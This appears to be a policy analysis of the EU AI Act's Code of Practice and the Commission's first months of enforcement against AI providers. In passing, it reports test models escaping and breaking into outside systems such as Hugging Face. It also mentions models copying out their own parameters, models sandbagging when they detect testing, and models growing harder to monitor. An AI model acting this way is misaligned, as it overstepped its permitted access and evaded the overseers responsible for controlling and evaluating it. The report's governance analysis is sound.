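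The Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues, 2025) adds most of the detail. If Osprey's developer has signed the Code, it must first write a Safety and Security Framework, a company policy on how it will assess risks and decide whether they are acceptable. The framework is due within four weeks of the notification and at least two weeks before release. For Osprey, the deadline is 22 February 2027, before training begins.

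Every signatory must assess four risks:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks;
- humans losing the ability to direct or shut down the model;
- help with large-scale cyberattacks;
- manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers.

The developer must also look for other systemic risks specific to the model. For each of the four specified risks, it defines measurable levels based mainly on what the model can do, including at least one the model has not reached. It states in advance which protections each level requires. The developer sets these limits itself but must justify them to the AI Office and leave a safety margin for errors in testing.

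During training, the developer runs lighter tests at points chosen in advance, such as after a certain amount of computation. Before release, it carries out a full assessment, in which it identifies and analyses the risks and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it must add protections and assess the model again. Under the Code, a developer may continue developing, selling or using a model only if it has judged the risks acceptable.

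Independent outside experts must normally test the model too. The developer can do without them if it searches early and finds nobody qualified, but it must then account for the extra uncertainty. The European Commission acknowledges that few established evaluators exist yet and that their methods may be inconsistent at first.

### The report to the AI Office

By the day of release, the developer must give the AI Office a Model Report. In it, the developer explains why it considers the risks acceptable and what would invalidate that conclusion. The report also includes the results of all relevant evaluations, with at least five randomly chosen examples of inputs and outputs from each, and any available reports by outside evaluators. The developer must also describe how it has used the model to build other models and how it plans to develop the model over the next six months.

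The developer sends the report to the AI Office through EU SEND, the European Commission's platform for receiving confidential documents from providers. It may remove information from this copy only if national security law requires it. The developer has to publish a summary of the report only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks.

Under the Code, the developer can release the model without waiting for approval. If the AI Office considers the developer to be acting in good faith, the developer can submit the full report up to 15 business days late, as long as an interim version explains the decision to release. The AI Office might therefore see the detailed test results three weeks after customers get the model.

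### Monitoring and incidents after release

After release, the developer must watch for signs that the risks are no longer acceptable. It can collect user feedback, reward people who report flaws, or look for misuse on public forums. It must also give enough independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on sale, and to the corresponding version with the fewest safety protections. It must not take legal action against evaluators who follow the rules, and it normally cannot delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days.

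The deadline for a first incident report depends on the harm and is counted from when the developer learns that its model was directly or indirectly involved in it.

| Type of incident | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's parameters or the model copying them out itself | 5 days |
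| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU duties that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |

A reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough to require a report. The developer must then send an update at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. Near misses don't need incident reports, though they may show that the developer's risk assessment is out of date.

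### When a new version needs a fresh assessment

Under the lifecycle rule, a new version from the same pre-training run counts as the same model, but it may need a new safety assessment. The Code requires one when the provider has reasonable grounds to believe that a change has materially undermined its case for accepting the risks.

Suppose Osprey's developer fine-tunes the model in December 2027 to make its answers shorter. Lighter tests will probably be enough. In February 2028, the developer uses reinforcement learning to make Osprey much better at finding security flaws in software. It must complete a full assessment and update the Model Report before releasing this new version, but it does not have to repeat parts of the old assessment that are still valid.

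The developer may need to update the report even if it hasn't retrained the model. Giving Osprey new tools or more computation for each answer could make it more dangerous, and so could using it in a way the developer did not foresee. The developer may also need to update the report after a serious incident or near miss involving another company's similar model, or after a better test shows that the original one missed something.

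The developer must also update the report at least every six months while Osprey is among its most capable models on the market. The first update is due by April 2028. Regular updates help to catch gradual change, since ten small changes to the model might each seem harmless but together make it much more capable. The developer can skip an update if it judges that the model's abilities and behaviour have not changed, or if it will release a more capable model within a month.

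### When a provider can rely on an earlier assessment

The Code reduces the work for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. Suppose Osprey's developer makes Osprey Mini, a compressed version that is cheaper to run. For a given risk, Mini qualifies if it meets three conditions. First, the developer must foresee no materially different way Mini could cause harm. Second, Mini must score no higher than Osprey on relevant lightweight benchmarks. Third, there must be no known difference between the models, or other reasonable ground, suggesting that the risk is materially higher. The developer may disregard small gains in ability that do not materially raise the risk.

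If Mini qualifies, the developer does not have to get outside evaluators to test it for that risk before release or give them free access afterwards. If Mini qualifies for every identified risk, the developer can also skip the six-monthly updates. The developer still has to identify Mini's risks and justify the comparison in a Model Report.

The reference model must normally have been through a full assessment, but a model released before the chapter came out in July 2025 can serve without having been assessed under the Code, provided that the developer knows enough about it and has no other reason to think its risks unacceptable. This exception is of little use for a new flagship, which would outscore a model from early 2025. It is more useful for a small new model with abilities similar to an old flagship's.

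There is a good case for allowing some reuse, because qualified evaluators are scarce and their time is better spent on Osprey than on a weaker version of it. But the developer decides whether the comparison holds, and deciding that it does removes the outside tests most likely to prove the developer wrong. Lightweight benchmarks could miss a dangerous ability that appears only when a model has better tools or more time. A model might also detect that it is being tested and deliberately perform badly, a problem that the Code requires developers to minimise in full evaluations.

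The AI Office can challenge the developer's reasoning, but it would rely largely on the developer's evidence. It could reduce this reliance by asking for outside tests on a sample of the versions that developers call similarly safe.

Reuse could also let small increases in risk build up if each version became the reference for the next. The Code seems to prevent this, because a reference model must have gone through the full assessment, and a model that went through only part of it arguably does not qualify. Under that reading, the developer would have to compare every later version with Osprey, not Mini. If Osprey stops being a valid reference, the developer has six months to find another or complete the work it skipped for Mini.

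### After the model is withdrawn

When Osprey's developer withdraws the last version in 2030, it can stop monitoring the model. It must keep its technical and safety documentation until at least October 2037, ten years after release, and its records of serious incidents for at least five years.

The developer must also keep protecting Osprey's parameters until it publishes or securely deletes them, because a thief could still run a withdrawn model. The Code lifts this requirement if a more capable model is freely available for download. That may well be the case by 2030, and stealing Osprey would then give an attacker little that they could not download legally.

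## The first months of enforcement

The European Commission sent its first formal questions to AI companies three weeks after its enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, and by October it was pressing OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. As of early December, there were no reports of a fine or formal case against a model provider.

### The Commission's powers

*EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) traces the Commission's powers to four articles of the Act. The Commission can request documents and information (Article 91), and it can evaluate a model and demand access to it for that purpose (Article 92). It can order a provider to meet its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model (Article 93). It can also impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Article 101). The 3% limit applies to any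 company with a turnover above €500 million.

A company also risks a fine if it gives false, incomplete or misleading answers or refuses access to a model. These powers apply wherever the company is headquartered (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), in force since 10 August, sets out the detailed procedure. To evaluate a model, the Commission can demand its source code and weights, and access to the servers that run it. It can also make the provider switch off any logging of what the evaluators do, which could otherwise let the provider see the tests and prepare its model for them.

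Before it fines a provider, the Commission must send its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. In urgent cases it can act sooner, for example by keeping a model off the market if it has preliminarily found a breach and sees a risk of serious harm.

The Commission usually holds a structured dialogue with the provider before it orders measures. The provider can offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding. The Act does not directly empower the Commission to interview a model provider's staff or search its offices, so the Commission depends heavily on what companies hand over.

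### Which powers reach an earlier model

The Commission can't fine a provider before 2 August 2027 for failing to document or assess an earlier model, because those duties don't apply until then. The Act is less clear about the Commission's other powers.

| Power | Can the Commission use it on an earlier model before August 2027? |
|---|---|
| Request information | Probably, at least to check that the model really is an earlier one |
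| Evaluate the model | Arguably, to investigate systemic risk |
| Order the provider to meet its model duties | No |
| Order the provider to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model | Arguably, if an evaluation raises serious concern about systemic risk |
| Fine the provider | Not for missing documents, but possibly for a false answer |

The uncertain cases depend on how one reads the transition rule. A provider could argue that the postponed obligations include answering questions and opening its model to evaluators. The Commission could reply that the rule postpones the provider's duties but leaves the Commission's powers in place, and that Article 92 lets it investigate systemic risk without first suspecting a breach. The Commission's argument seems better where a model is dangerous, since the transition is meant to give companies time for paperwork and new procedures.

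The power to request information matters most for later releases such as Claude Opus 4.1. A false answer about the model's pre-training run could lead to a fine even if the model qualified for the 2027 deadline.

### Staff and outside help

The AI Office has more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, gave these figures to the European Parliament before the office's enforcement powers began (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). She added that most of the safety unit's staff have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reports that the unit that evaluates models has 36 people. The two counts may describe the same unit at different times.

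Either way, the team is small for supervising every developer of advanced models in the world. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, supports the team. By 10 September, ENISA was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, Cornelißen reports. The AI Office can also call on a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts, who can alert it to systemic risks, according to the European Commission.

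The AI Office may also get information from people who deal with the companies. Mätzler notes that it has launched a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a reporting channel for businesses that build on others' models. These channels could partly make up for the fact that the Office can't interview employees.

### The first requests for information

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, gives this date and quotes the document's title, "Simple request for information". The date fits Virkkunen's statement to Euractiv on 26 August that the Commission had used its new powers for the first time that week. Some reports mention 1 September, the day the Commission publicly confirmed the requests, as The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) shows.

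More than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received information requests, according to *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026). The Commission did not name the companies. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Mistral did not immediately reply when Euractiv asked whether the Commission had contacted them.

The Commission asked more than 30 companies how they comply with EU copyright rules. Virkkunen said the Commission had contacted developers that had not published the training-content form or had not answered informal questions about copyright.

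Providers of models with systemic risk also had to answer questions about their safety duties under Article 55, Mätzler reports. Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission asked how developers prevent people, or an AI, from stealing a model, and how much access they give outside evaluators. It also asked what they do with safety recommendations from outsiders and how they monitor a model's use after release.

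Not every leading developer received these questions in August. Virkkunen explained that the Commission had already been in close dialogue with some of them for months. If a company received no request, that did not mean the Commission was satisfied with it.

A request for information is not a formal investigation, though one may follow. Euractiv reports that if a company fails to answer, the Commission can send a further request and then impose a fine. Mätzler sees the requests as the end of a cooperative period in which providers could still prepare. The AI Office now expects providers to have checked whether their models pose systemic risk, written the documents, and either signed the Code of Practice or found another way to comply.

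### Questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

In the summer of 2026, AI models that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing broke into the computer systems of outside organisations, including Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models.

According to Foo (2026), officials said on 31 July that both companies had told the Commission about the incidents before they became public. The officials expected more information from the companies and left open whether they would follow up.

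The Commission's tone hardened in September. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was high time for the providers to "get their house in order", Cornelißen reports. He said the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases. He confirmed that it was in close contact with both companies, but the Commission did not say whether either had received a formal request.

By mid-October, the AI Office had sent information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic after judging the documents they had provided voluntarily to be insufficient, according to a Euronews report described in detail in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) notes that Virkkunen did not name the companies when she spoke about the requests in Dublin on 14 October. Their identification therefore depends on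 Euronews, although the Swiss news site Inside IT had also reported two days earlier, in *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026), that the Commission was demanding answers from them.

It is unclear exactly when OpenAI and Anthropic received their requests. Both were already talking to the Commission, and Cornelißen reports that the August letters went mainly to companies that were not. The AI Office most likely relied on voluntary answers at first, then sent the two companies formal requests in September or early October.

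The Commission also consulted its Scientific Panel, which held a special meeting on 9 October about incidents in which developers lost control of models. Bot Mutiny, again citing Euronews, reports that the experts saw inadequate security and safety practices at leading labs and feared that many incidents went unreported.

In November, the Commission asked both companies for more details, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). It asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessments and their security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

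### Does the Act cover a model under test?

OpenAI and Anthropic could argue that the Act did not apply to the incidents, because Article 2(8) excludes testing before a model's release. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing, and that its drafters never envisaged agents escaping from tests. He called it "a bit of a stretch" to say that a company has put an agent into service when the agent escapes.

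An anonymous Commission official argued the opposite to Euronews, saying that the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing but that the Act applies once a model escapes and affects the EU market. The Hugging Face incident affected customers in the EU. The Commission compares a model's escape to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

No named expert defends that argument in the reports on the dispute. The closest support comes from Matteo Pistillo, who argues that a developer can put a model into service by using it internally. His argument helps the Commission only if the developer was using the model for its own work, and it is harder to apply to a model that was only being tested.

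Scannell's reading fits the text better. The exemption in Article 2(8) depends on whether the provider has released the model, not on where a test has effects. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but the Act defines this as testing a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, a definition that fits an unplanned escape poorly.

The lifecycle rule may give the Commission a stronger argument. Stan reports that one of the OpenAI models that escaped was Sol, then the company's flagship. OpenAI may not yet have released Sol in the EU, but Sol may share a pre-training run with GPT-5.5, which had been on the EU market since April 2026. If so, the Commission would count them as one model already on the market, and the exemption for testing before release would no longer clearly apply. OpenAI would find it awkward to dispute this if it also relied on the shared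 run to explain why Sol has no training-content summary of its own.

The Commission could still have difficulty because the incidents became public in July, before it had the power to fine. Its case would be stronger if it could show that a company's security was still inadequate after 2 August. The AI Office can ask about that without resolving the dispute over testing, because both companies have other models on the EU market and must protect them.

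### How the Dublin study graded the summaries

Outsiders can investigate missing and vague training-content summaries more easily than safety practices. Blankvoort and colleagues did the most systematic check, and presented their method at the 2026 FAccT conference on fairness and accountability in computing.

In January 2026, the researchers looked for summaries with search engines and AI search tools. They also checked model repositories, companies' legal pages and technical reports by hand. They started with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral and xAI and found no summaries. They then used an index of open-source AI to identify other developers, and found four summaries and a similar document for Microsoft's Phi-4.

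The researchers check 242 items to grade a summary. Each item scores one if the information is sufficient, half if it is partly sufficient and zero if it is not, and important items carry more weight. The transparency grade reflects whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct, and the usefulness grade reflects whether people can find and understand it. One researcher scored each document and another checked the result.

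| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | 92.9% (A) | 97.1% (A+) |
| Bielik v3 11B Instruct | SpeakLeash | 88.0% (B+) | 71.1% (C+) |
| Bria 3.2 | Bria AI | 87.0% (B+) | 94.7% (A) |
| SmolLM3-3B | Hugging Face | 82.5% (B+) | 86.0% (B+) |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | 33.3% (D) | 24.5% (F) |

These results show that small developers could complete the template to a good standard months before enforcement began. This makes it harder for a large company to argue that the task is too difficult, but it could still argue that the answers would reveal trade secrets.

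The grades do not measure legal compliance. The researchers counted optional fields as mandatory to reward companies that go beyond the minimum, so a company could lose marks without breaking any rule. They also left out questions that did not apply, which gave some companies fewer chances to lose marks. Bria AI, for example, trained its model only on licensed data, which the template covers in less detail than web crawling. A second researcher reviewed the first one's scores instead of scoring the documents independently, so the absence of disagreement is weak evidence that the grades are reliable.

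### Eighty summaries found and 46 judged missing

The number of summaries has grown quickly since January. By 7 August, AIAL, the lab where two of the three researchers work, had found 39 and judged another 20 to be missing. By early December, it had found 80, graded 64 of them, and judged 46 to be missing.

| Provider | Summaries graded | Transparency | Usefulness | Judged missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
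| Google | 2 | C+ | C | 14 |
| OpenAI | 6 | C+ | D+ | 4 |
| Anthropic | 8 | C, except C+ for Claude Haiku 5.5 | D+ | 6 |
| Meta | 3 | C | D+ | 0 |

The best grades still go to much smaller developers. One summary from the French company Pleias has an A+ for both transparency and usefulness. None of the four large companies has a grade above C+.

"Missing" is the lab's own preliminary judgement. Some of these summaries may be on pages the researchers did not find, and others, such as the one for Claude Opus 4.1, may not be due yet.

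The total also depends on how one counts versions. AIAL lists four releases of FLUX.2, an image model by Black Forest Labs, as four missing summaries. If all four came from one pre-training run, a single document that named them all might be enough. The same reasoning applies to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. Meta's count of zero missing summaries does not prove full compliance, because AIAL has not listed Meta's later Muse models as either found or missing.

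The count of 80 has the opposite problem, because it includes summaries that companies did not yet have to publish, such as those for Microsoft's older Phi models. Combining the two figures therefore does not show that 63% of models comply.

### The dispute over thin summaries

After the large companies published summaries, the dispute shifted from whether the summaries existed to whether they contained enough information. On 7 August, Euractiv reported that AI labs disagreed with the EU over "half-hearted" disclosures. The Commission has questioned whether the leading companies comply, but OpenAI says its summaries meet its obligations. In January, according to Blankvoort and colleagues, Google and OpenAI had told Euractiv that they were still working out what the rules required.

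The two sides can reasonably disagree about what counts as a "sufficiently detailed" description of licensed or synthetic data, but much less so about the missing lists of most-crawled domains, which the template specifically calls for. If the Commission brings a case over a thin summary, this omission would be the easiest to prove.

The August requests may not have addressed the problem. Virkkunen's explanation covered developers that had published no form or had ignored informal questions. A company that had published a vague form and replied to the Commission would not clearly fall into either group. AIAL, citing Euractiv, says that the AI Office is investigating compliance with the summary requirement, but does not say whether the investigation covers the quality of published summaries.

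### No fine by December 2026

According to Uuk, the Commission was still gathering information from AI labs in late November. Four months without a fine is not unusual. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* compares the AI Act with the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The Commission opened formal proceedings against X within months after that law's main duties took effect for the largest platforms, but none of the early cases under the law led to a fine in the first year.

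Some campaigners want the Commission to move faster. In an open letter to EU leaders, the think tank The Future Society and two other organisations called on it to follow its requests with evaluations, removals from the market and fines. Two members of the European Parliament and the computer scientist Stuart Russell were among those who joined them. They also argued that the EU must be able to verify the training computation and test results that companies report, because the strictest duties rely on companies' own declarations.

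That second demand may matter more than an early fine. The AI Office can already ask which releases share a pre-training run and whether a model has crossed the systemic-risk threshold, but the answers are of little use if nobody can verify them. An evaluation with access to the weights could help, because engineers can compare two models' weights for signs that one came from the other.

The Commission normally has five years to impose a fine, but for a continuing breach the five years start only when the breach ends. A provider that never publishes a required summary therefore remains at risk of a fine, however long it waits.
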